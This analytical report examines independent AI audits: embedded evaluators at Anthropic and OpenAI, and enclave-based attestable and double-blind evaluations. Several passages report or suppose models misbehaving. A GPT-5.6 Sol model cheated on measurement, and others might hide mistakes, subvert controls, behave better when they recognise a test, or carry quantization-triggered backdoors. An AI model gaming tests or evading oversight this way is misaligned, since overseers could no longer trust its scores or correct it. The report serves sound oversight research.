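The first and third problems do not always require an embedded auditor, since a provider could offer earlier versions and training records remotely. The second is a stronger reason for embedding, because finding out whether staff follow a written procedure usually means talking to them and seeing their records. METR had reached a similar view in June. It thought that the overt misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol was in one respect reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model appeared to behave better, METR would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

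In September the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them continuing "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and publish the terms of their access. It also says that a provider should not own or govern its evaluator, that the two should have no other significant business together, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Each provider should embed several organisations and let them report disagreements with each other or with its staff.

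### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work under these terms. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic said it made the arrangement because it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would see that information and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

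Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though it gives them less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, gave an early indication of how redaction works. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was entitled to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

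METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

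These redactions left the main conclusions alone but affected the evidence more broadly. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to put it together. Readers cannot weigh that material themselves, so they have to accept METR's judgement on a difficult question. The arrangement therefore reduces the need to trust Anthropic on *no suppression* but increases the need to trust METR on *sound judgement*.

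NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted that the report had raised concern about how close leading companies were to using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation of the practice. Evidently, conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic can be published under this process. Only METR and Anthropic know whether the withheld evidence would have made readers more or less worried.

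### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation assesses a defined subject and receives the internal resources OpenAI considers relevant to that subject. These can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with the researchers responsible.

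Apollo's agreement puts six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether training encourages this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement, and calls this "meta-transparency". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on disclosure:

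- Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.
- OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.
- Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
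- If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but a damaging finding often rests on confidential details. Suppose Apollo found that a particular training method had encouraged a model to hide its mistakes. OpenAI could object to publishing the method, which competitors might copy, and readers would then see the conclusion without the facts they need to judge it. The right to explain the effect of a redaction matters most in a case like this, because Apollo could at least tell readers that the evidence exists and that OpenAI removed it.

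The rule on employees' statements also has a reasonable purpose. A single employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a public report should not present an offhand remark as fact. But the most useful statement an employee can make to an auditor may be that an official account is wrong, and the company has the least reason to confirm that. If OpenAI refused, Apollo would need independent evidence or could report only the refusal.

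Apollo is also restricted in talking to employees: if one whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore cannot raise a concern with Apollo discreetly, which is a real problem given the October dismissals. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

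Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce does not consider the arrangement comparable to employee-like access.

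Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Apollo argues that the greatest risks arise before release, and if that is right, the restriction is serious. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that Transluce cannot resolve with the company's staff and executives. The public has to trust the committee to act on the findings about internal models.

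METR's agreement with OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, and the two have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of its findings.

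The table compares the terms of four of these arrangements.

| Term | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | METR at Anthropic (from October) | Apollo Research at OpenAI (from November) | Transluce at OpenAI (from December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Models through an API, with raw chain of thought | Six staff with employee-like access | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks on site, with a few models and selected internal tests |
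| Payment | None | None | None that depends on the result, under OpenAI's general rules | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | OpenAI approves the whole post | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
| Delay | Until OpenAI approves | While Anthropic checks for redactions | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one |
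| Publication | METR, with OpenAI's approval | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, on released models only |

OpenAI had already explained its interest in delays when it published seven principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) highlights one of them, which calls for time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a weakness that attackers could exploit. For other findings, a relying party needs to know how long the delay can last, because a warning about a model loses much of its value once the company has replaced that model.

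Critics compared the agreements with Altman's September promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz accepted that the programme was valuable, that its partners were credible, and that no one had forced OpenAI to start it, but judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment. That judgment seems fair, and Transluce's description of its access supports it.

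### The auditor's independence

Under the new terms, the public depends more on the auditors, who have seen the evidence that the provider removed. The auditors' independence therefore matters more than it did when they tested a model through an API and anyone could later try the released version.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments. Donors fund it, and in August it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, so it is unlikely to need a fee from any provider. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units providers use to measure model usage. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

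The free tokens save METR money, but the access may be harder to replace. METR lists 15 reports on particular models and produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR can test a closed model independently once it is public, but needs the provider's permission to see an unreleased model or the raw chain of thought. Brundage and colleagues had warned that an auditor may soften its findings to keep its access, and refusing payment does not remove that incentive. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out operational as well as financial dependence, which is a demanding standard for an organisation whose work requires the provider's cooperation.

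Auditors' personal ties to AI companies are a separate concern. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. Some critics objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long worried about risks from AI. AI companies and safety officials answered that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading companies are well suited to evaluate those companies' models.

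Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges noted that in financial auditing, having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be a conflict of interest. Gyges also considered METR too small for the task. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks, but Gyges pointed out that any authority METR has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it.

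METR's November report is some evidence against the idea that its social ties make it unwilling to publish unwelcome conclusions, although nobody can know whether an auditor without those ties would have written a harsher report. Better disclosure or different staff could also reduce the conflicts of interest. The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because neither change would stop a provider from ending an arrangement that became inconvenient, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator's examiners in this way.

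*The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the offer down. The refusal is a sign of independence, and the open letter's ban on ownership was never breached. But Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's project, whose main audience was OpenAI's researchers, looked a lot like contract work. Such work may be useful to OpenAI without giving outsiders much assurance.

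### Access and evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) identifies a problem that better contracts do not solve. Providers have committed to giving outside evaluators access, and the next question is how to make the results useful. An auditor may have seen everything relevant and still have nothing that lets someone else check its conclusion.

METR's experience shows two ways this can happen. It had access to GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw chain of thought, but could not measure the model reliably because it cheated. At Anthropic, METR had far more information, but the material was ambiguous and much of it was never made public. More access would not have made the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement reliable, and publishing more of the Anthropic material would not have resolved its ambiguity. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*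 (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Outside groups can only verify clearly stated claims, and AI companies do not usually make structured, standard claims about risk. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on a company's tests because it learned to do well on them in training. Cotra wanted more of the evidence to be public, so that people could develop standards by arguing about it. Providers would object that publishing the evidence helps competitors and attackers, which is why they embed evaluators.

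Apollo Research addresses the lack of clear claims by having the developer state them. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. It also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. One of the claims in Apollo's work at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute this claim, but supporting it requires a search broad enough that the auditor would probably have found an attempt if there had been one.

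Restricted access therefore makes the claim harder to support than to refute. Apollo could refute it from a small selection of records, but to support it Apollo would have to know how OpenAI chose the selection and what it left out. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale had warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo's terms allow it to publish an inconclusive result and name the restrictions that caused it.

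## Attestable Audits

A contract can give an auditor the right to say that a provider withheld evidence, but readers still have to trust both organisations' accounts of the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, describes a way to replace some of that trust with signed records from an enclave. The design assumes that the provider will not share its weights, that the auditor will share its test only with a regulator, and that someone else owns the computers. An enclave runs the test and publishes a signed score. Users can later check that the model answering their questions is the one that received that score.

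### Goals and adversaries

The design has six security goals.

| Goal | What it requires | How the design pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the exact model | The enclave hashes the model that the provider uploads |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test | The enclave also hashes the test's code and questions |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the test both stay secret | Each side encrypts its upload with a key that it shares only with the enclave |
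| Transparency | Anyone can inspect the enclave's own software and see the hashes of the model and the test | The software and its build instructions are public, and the hashes go into a public log |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session survives into the next | Each session gets a new enclave with blank memory and no permanent storage |
| Output verifiability | A user can confirm which model produced an answer | The enclave signs an attestation for each answer |

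The design's threat model also includes two adversaries. The network adversary can read, alter or forge messages between the parties. The physical and privileged adversary controls the machine, and can copy its memory, return it to an earlier state or look for secrets in side channels such as timing. The threat model excludes denial of service, so the design does not guarantee protection against a host that switches the machine off.

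Both adversaries attack the machine or its messages, so they don't include a provider that repeats an audit until the score improves or an auditor that writes a poor test.

### Preparing a smaller model

Some enclaves have too little memory for a large model. The provider can shrink the model by *quantization*, which rounds each weight to a less precise number. Storing a weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the size of the model to about a quarter. If the provider did this privately, nobody else could tell whether the small model really came from the large one, so the preparation protocol does it inside an enclave:

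1. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes an attestation containing the public key.
2. The provider checks the attestation and creates a second key, k, which it uses to encrypt the model, M. It then uses the enclave's public key to wrap k so that only the enclave can recover it, and sends both.
3. The enclave recovers k, decrypts M and produces the quantized version, M<sub>q</sub>.
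4. The enclave hashes both models and publishes an attestation, A<sub>M→Mq</sub>, containing the two hashes. It returns M<sub>q</sub> to the provider in encrypted form and shuts down.

Anyone who later sees a model with the second hash can confirm that an enclave derived it from the model with the first hash. The provider can skip this protocol if the full model fits in the enclave.

### Running the audit

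The audit protocol uses the same key exchange twice. A new enclave publishes its public key in an attestation. The provider encrypts M<sub>q</sub> with one key, and the auditor encrypts the test with another. The test consists of the audit dataset, which contains the questions, and the audit code, which submits them and scores the answers. The enclave can decrypt both uploads, but neither party can decrypt the other's.

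The auditor's secret code runs next to the provider's weights, so the enclave runs both the audit code and the model in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area from which they cannot alter the enclave's own software or the hashes it has taken. If the model's architecture is public, its code can go into the public image, leaving only the weights to protect.

The audit code then returns a single aggregate result, R, which is how the design limits output. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so it can carry just under nine bits, while the weights of an 8-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight come to 32 billion bits. However, the published pseudocode doesn't check the form of R before publishing it. A provider should look for this check in the enclave's software before uploading anything, because audit code that could return a long text could hide weights in it.

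The score can also leak information from the auditor to the provider. Because the model receives the audit questions, a provider could design it to get some of them wrong so that its score reveals something about them. Nine bits from one audit are of little use, but they add up if the provider can repeat the audit.

Finally, the enclave publishes the result R with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test, then shuts down. According to the text, the attestation also covers the result, but the pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the signing step. A real implementation would have to sign the result too, because otherwise someone could attach a different score to a genuine attestation.

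The attestations go into a *transparency log*, a public record in which anyone can see additions and no entry can be removed unnoticed. The hashes do not reveal the weights or the questions, but someone who later obtains a file can use them to confirm that it is the one the enclave used.

### Tying a user's answer to the audited model

So far, nothing stops a provider from submitting an excellent model for the audit and serving a cheaper one afterwards. The inference protocol deals with this substitution:

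1. A new enclave downloads the attestations from the earlier protocols and includes them in its own, along with a new public key. This commits it to a particular audited model before any user sends a question.
2. The provider encrypts its model and uploads it. The enclave hashes the model and compares the hash with the one in the attestations. If they differ, the enclave shuts down.
3. The user's software checks the enclave's attestation and encrypts the prompt, p.
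4. The enclave runs the model in a sandbox and obtains the answer, x. It returns x with an attestation covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result R.

The comparison in step 2 stops the swap, because a change to a single weight produces a different hash. A provider might also divert only a fraction of its requests to another model, which is hard to detect from the answers alone. The attestation in step 4 helps here, because a diverted answer would arrive without a valid one. A user who receives a harmful answer can take the attestation to a regulator as proof that a model with a good score produced it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could similarly show a court which model was driving during an accident.

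These guarantees help only users whose software carries out the checks, and if the provider wrote that software, the user is relying on the provider again. They also cover the weights better than the rest of the product. Hidden instructions or a filter built into the enclave's software would change its measurement, so an expert could find them, but the protocol does not require the audit to have used the same instructions or filter. A tool such as web search would send part of the conversation outside the enclave. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it has the same hash during the audit and afterwards, so comparing hashes would not reveal the change in behaviour.

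*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate design with a similar name, connects a model's weights to its answers in much the same way. An open-source server inside an enclave hashes the weights it loads and puts the hash in its attestation. A certificate from an earlier enclave links that hash to a benchmark score. Imamura's working prototype only runs a security scanner on a Python script.

Few customers can use such a protocol yet. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not offer enclave-protected answers through their APIs. Customers of those APIs therefore have no attestation to check. A provider could still build the protocol itself, because both companies sell enclaves as a separate cloud service.

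### The prototype and its cost

The Cambridge prototype used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, quantized to 4 bits. It ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, and answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. XSum asks for short summaries of news articles, and the prototype scored each summary by its similarity to a reference summary. ToxicChat contains messages people have sent to chatbots, including attempts to bypass safeguards, and a separate program counted the toxic replies. The trial tested whether the design works at a tolerable speed. The model and benchmarks were all public, so the trial involved no real secrets.

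The table compares the enclave with two ordinary machines and with a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs these models. The GPU ran the model at its full 16-bit precision. Speeds and prices are measured by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
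| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summary (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave's scores were close to those of the two ordinary machines, which ran the same quantized model. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences to randomness in how the model chooses its words, and the GPU's higher MMLU score to its greater precision and a different context window size.

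The enclave generated 1.84 tokens per second, so a summary of typical length (38 tokens) takes about 20 seconds, compared with about a fifth of a second on the GPU.

The paper states that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but the costs in its own table, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure instead compares the GPU with an ordinary 4-core machine without an enclave, which cost $2.61. Adding the enclave multiplies the cost by a further 2.2.

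Most of that factor of 2.2 comes from renting extra cores rather than from encryption. A Nitro enclave takes its cores from a larger host machine, so the researchers had to rent eight cores to give the enclave four. With four cores on each side, the enclave was only about 10 per cent slower. The main expense was running a language model without a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports similarly small slowdowns for Llama 2 models: enclaves on ordinary processors reduced throughput by less than 10 per cent, and the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU reduced it by 4 to 8 per cent.

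Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version on GPUs to have an overhead of perhaps five times. Later measurements are much lower. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on the same type of GPU with and without protection. At a fixed rate of requests, the unprotected GPU produced 17.7 per cent more tokens per second with the smaller model and 21.1 per cent more with the larger, so each token took about 1.2 times as much GPU time with protection. They had turned off Secure Boot, one of the machine's security features, so they measured speed on a system that was not fully secured.

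In the 2025 paper, a protected model also had to fit on one GPU. NVIDIA now states that its B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight linked GPUs, at up to 98 per cent of normal performance. That figure is NVIDIA's own best case, but auditing a large model would be affordable even if performance were considerably worse.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) has since attested all three steps (quantization, evaluation and answering) on an H100 with a protected Intel processor. Running all of MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B took about eight minutes. Attestation took about 12 seconds of that when the questions were already in memory, and about a minute when the machine read and hashed them from disk one at a time.

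Attestation can substantially delay answers to users, because the machine has to hash the entire model first. Hashing added about 29 seconds to a session, which tripled the time for a single prompt but lengthened a session of fifty prompts by only 13 per cent. The Cambridge design starts a new enclave for every session, so it would incur this delay each time.

### The compressed copy and the original

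The Cambridge paper describes the preparation protocol as a way for a provider to deploy the full model, M, while convincing others that the audit of the quantized model, M<sub>q</sub>, is a valid approximation. The attestation only partly supports this claim, because it proves that an enclave derived M<sub>q</sub> from M but not that the two models behave alike.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to defeat a model's safeguards, while its standard 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 per cent. An audit of that copy would have made the original look safer than it was.

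Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed the opposite change on a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The original produced harmful content in 18.0 per cent of cases and the 4-bit copy in 24.2 per cent. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

There is no simple correction for this effect. When Kaya replaced the real rounding errors with random ones of the same size, the average change was close to zero, so the direction of the shift depended on the particular errors. Testing general ability did not reveal the shift either. With the rounding errors halved, the Llama model scored almost the same on a standard measure of language ability, but it already complied 5.8 percentage points less often. Kaya concludes that each copy needs its own comparison with the original.

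The prototype used a format called Q4_K_M, which did not shift either of the two models Kaya tested with it, but neither model was Llama-3.1-8B. Schnabl and colleagues compared 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B and counted 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies in 500, respectively. With so few toxic replies, the test could hardly have detected anything less than a doubling of the rate.

A dishonest provider might also deliberately make the quantized model behave differently from the original. Kaya cites researchers who built models that were harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantized. An auditor would have to worry about the reverse, a model whose quantized copy behaves well while the original does not.

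The provider could close the gap by deploying the quantized copy, so that the audited and deployed hashes match. It could also have the enclave run both versions on the same prompts and publish the difference. But since enclaves with GPUs can now hold much larger models, the simplest solution is to audit the original model.

### A test that outsiders cannot read

Schnabl and colleagues say that their design protects sensitive data even when the provider and the auditor do not trust each other. This is largely right for secrecy, because both rely on the sandbox, the output limit and the hardware vendor instead of each other. The auditor never holds the weights, so the provider does not have to rely on the auditor's discretion, and the auditor does not need the provider's promise to keep no logs. In the prototype, the vendor is Amazon, which also owns the machines. Running the audit on several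 vendors' chips would let a relying party choose which attestation to believe, but one compromised chip could then expose the secrets.

The design also largely removes the need for the *faithful testing* assumption. The auditor cannot skip difficult questions or change the score afterwards, because the attestation covers the code, the questions and the result.

It does much less for *sound judgement*. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test, and everyone else sees only a score and a hash. For example, in the prototype's MMLU test, the marking program could not read some of the model's answers. Counting them as wrong gave a score of 51.4 per cent, and leaving them out gave 57.4 per cent. Both rules are defensible, and an enclave would sign either score. A program with a different marking rule would have a different hash, but an outsider would not know which hash belonged to which rule.

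An auditor that wanted to please a provider could write a test that any model would pass. The regulator's approval is the safeguard against this. Without a regulator, outsiders have only the auditor's word that the test is good.

It would help if the auditor published the audit code and kept only the questions secret, so that anyone could inspect the marking rules. The enclave would then need to hash the code and the questions separately, whereas the pseudocode hashes them together. The auditor could also publish the questions after retiring the test. Readers could then judge the quality of the questions and check them against the hash in the log to confirm that the enclave had used them, though by then readers may have relied on the score for a year or more.

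Imamura takes the more open approach from the start. It makes the audit's settings public, including the rules for any code scanner and the instructions for any AI model that reviews the code, so a relying party can judge whether the audit is worth anything. But the developer can also read the settings and prepare for them. This matters less for a scanner that looks for known security flaws than for an exam whose questions have to be new to the model.

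### Publishing only the best run

An attestation describes one run of a test, not how many other runs there were. Imamura acknowledges that a developer may "run many audits and disclose only favourable ones", and advises relying parties to specify in advance which audits they require instead of accepting whatever certificates a developer presents. A developer then can't choose the easiest test, but can still take the required one repeatedly.

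In the prototype, the same quantized model scored 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent on MMLU on three machines. A provider that published only the best result would report a score four percentage points above the worst, and the attestation would still be genuine. The auditor could fix the random numbers in the audit code so that the same model always produced the same score, but the provider could still submit slightly different versions of the model.

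Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which did not use enclaves. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that the site did not require providers to publish every score and did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. The paper recommends that every score become permanently public on submission, and suggests limiting each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time.

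The Cambridge protocol makes secret repetition harder because the auditor has to encrypt the test for each new enclave. The provider therefore cannot run the audit alone, and the auditor always knows how many runs there have been. But relying parties may still not know, just as most readers of Chatbot Arena did not know about the private variants, although its organisers did. A relying party needs a way to learn the number of runs without depending on the auditor to disclose it.

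The protocol already publishes an attestation before either side uploads anything. If the transparency log included one for every run that started, a reader could count the runs that led to no result. However, an entry at that stage contains only the enclave's measurement and public key. It doesn't identify the model or the test, so a reader could not tell whether an unfinished run came from a provider's bad score, another company's audit or a machine crash.

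A more useful rule would require a second log entry, made after both uploads and before the first question, with the provider's name and the hashes of the model and the test. The enclave would start only after the log confirmed this entry. Imamura describes an existing type of log, a code transparency service, which returns a receipt for each claim it registers and could be adapted for this purpose.

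A provider that operates the host machine could see a poor score and cut the connection before the score reaches the log. The design does not protect against this, because it excludes denial of service. If the start of each test also had to be logged, the log would still show that a named provider had started a particular test on a particular model and that no result had followed. One missing result might be due to a crash, and the provider could repeat the run with the same hashes to prove it, but ten missing results followed by an excellent score would be hard to explain.

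The log would not record practice outside the enclave, so a provider could write its own questions in the style of the secret test and choose the model that answered them best. Providers might also object that regular entries would show competitors how often they test new models. This is a real drawback, but without a record of the other runs, anyone relying on the scores has no protection against selective publication, however good the enclave is.

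### Cove and reusable workflows

Each of the three Cambridge protocols produces an attestation that includes the hashes of the protocol's inputs and outputs. A reader can link the attestations by checking that the output hash from one step matches the input hash in the next. For example, the quantized model produced by the preparation protocol must have the same hash as the model used in the audit.

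Other audits need different steps and parties. For example, a second auditor might want to test the same model, or a regulator might want to confirm that a test is the version it approved. Until recently, researchers designed a new protocol for each such audit and had to establish again why the whole process was trustworthy.

*Cove*, published in 2026, offers a common set of building blocks instead. It combines attested computations into multi-stage workflows in which several parties can each keep their weights, code or data secret. It describes three applications: answers from a model whose capabilities an enclave has attested, confidential benchmarks like the Cambridge ones, and a scheme for verifying capabilities between two parties. The code is public, and the researchers have demonstrated the confidential benchmark from start to finish.

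Their implementation runs on protected Intel processors through dstack, an open-source system that lets developers put ordinary software into an enclave without rewriting it. Anyone can rebuild dstack's operating system from its source and compare the hash. Sharing components means reviewers have fewer programs to examine for each new audit. But dstack and Cove's own code become part of the trusted computing base, and a flaw in either could affect every workflow built on them.

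## Google's double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model

The Cambridge prototype ran a test inside an enclave and signed the score, but its model and questions were public. When both are secret, the two sides must also agree on what the enclave may do with them. OpenMined has tried this twice, in 2024 with public stand-ins and in 2026 with a proprietary Google model and unpublished questions.

### The 2024 trial

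OpenMined ran the first trial with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how it worked. The trial used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions.

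Anthropic and the institute each set up a server running PySyft, OpenMined's software for letting people run computations on data they cannot see. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Each server held the supposedly secret asset and a *mock* version that had the same format and accepted the same commands but had invented contents.

The mocks let a researcher write and test the evaluation code without seeing either real asset. The researcher then submitted the code to both organisations, with rules on what it could read and return and when it could run. Staff on each side reviewed and signed it. The servers then sent the real assets to the enclave, which ran the code, returned the results only to the researcher and shut down.

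Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 per cent. The participants spent the rest reaching an agreement. The team thought better engineering could easily shorten the 71 seconds.

Approving the code would probably take far longer than half an hour in a real audit. Nobody in the trial had secrets to protect, and everyone who had to approve the code was available at once. The researcher could also import any outside software package, and a large one would take much longer than that to review carefully.

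Approval protects both sides only if reviewers notice what the code can do. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) warns that PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code without isolating it, so a harmful function that a reviewer missed could take over the server. The 2026 evaluation used a later version.

Participants in the trial found the technical detail overwhelming and wanted something as simple as the lock icon that shows web users their connection is secure. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would matter for a proprietary model.

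### Approving code that the other side has hidden

*Double Blind Evals*, a 2026 paper by Trask and colleagues, addresses the second problem. In an audit, two users share the enclave and need protection from each other as well as from the computer's owner. A provider and an auditor often cannot both read the whole program first, as Yao's millionaires could, because their programs contain secrets too. The provider's *inference code*, the program that runs the model, would reveal the model's architecture, and the auditor's code might reveal how the auditor scores the answers.

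The proposed solution relies on the fact that even a secret program consists of ordinary steps. A language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, using functions from public software libraries such as PyTorch. The arrangement of these steps may be valuable, but the function that adds two tables is public and cannot send data over a network.

The provider can therefore redact sensitive passages of its code and let the enclave check them. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden passages call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can communicate with the outside. The auditor reads the visible code and the result of the check, then decides whether to approve. The auditor can hide parts of its own code in the same way, with a list that also excludes functions that could expose the provider's secrets.

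The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The provider gathers its weights and inference code, the auditor gathers its questions and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave with a GPU, usually in a commercial cloud, and pays for it. The enclave runs PySyft.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to test against. They can skip this if the model accepts requests in a standard format.
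5. Each side uploads its private files and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each side reviews the other's redacted code and the report on the hidden passages, then tells the enclave whether it approves.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one side or both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

The private files enter the enclave before the code has final approval, so both sides rely on PySyft to keep the code from running early.

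The list of permitted functions controls where data can go but does not determine how the model behaves. A provider could build a hidden filter from permitted arithmetic alone that recognises dangerous questions and replaces the answers with refusals. The filter would pass the check because it sends nothing out, and the model would look safer than the version customers use. The auditor would still have to trust the provider for the *deployed model* assumption.

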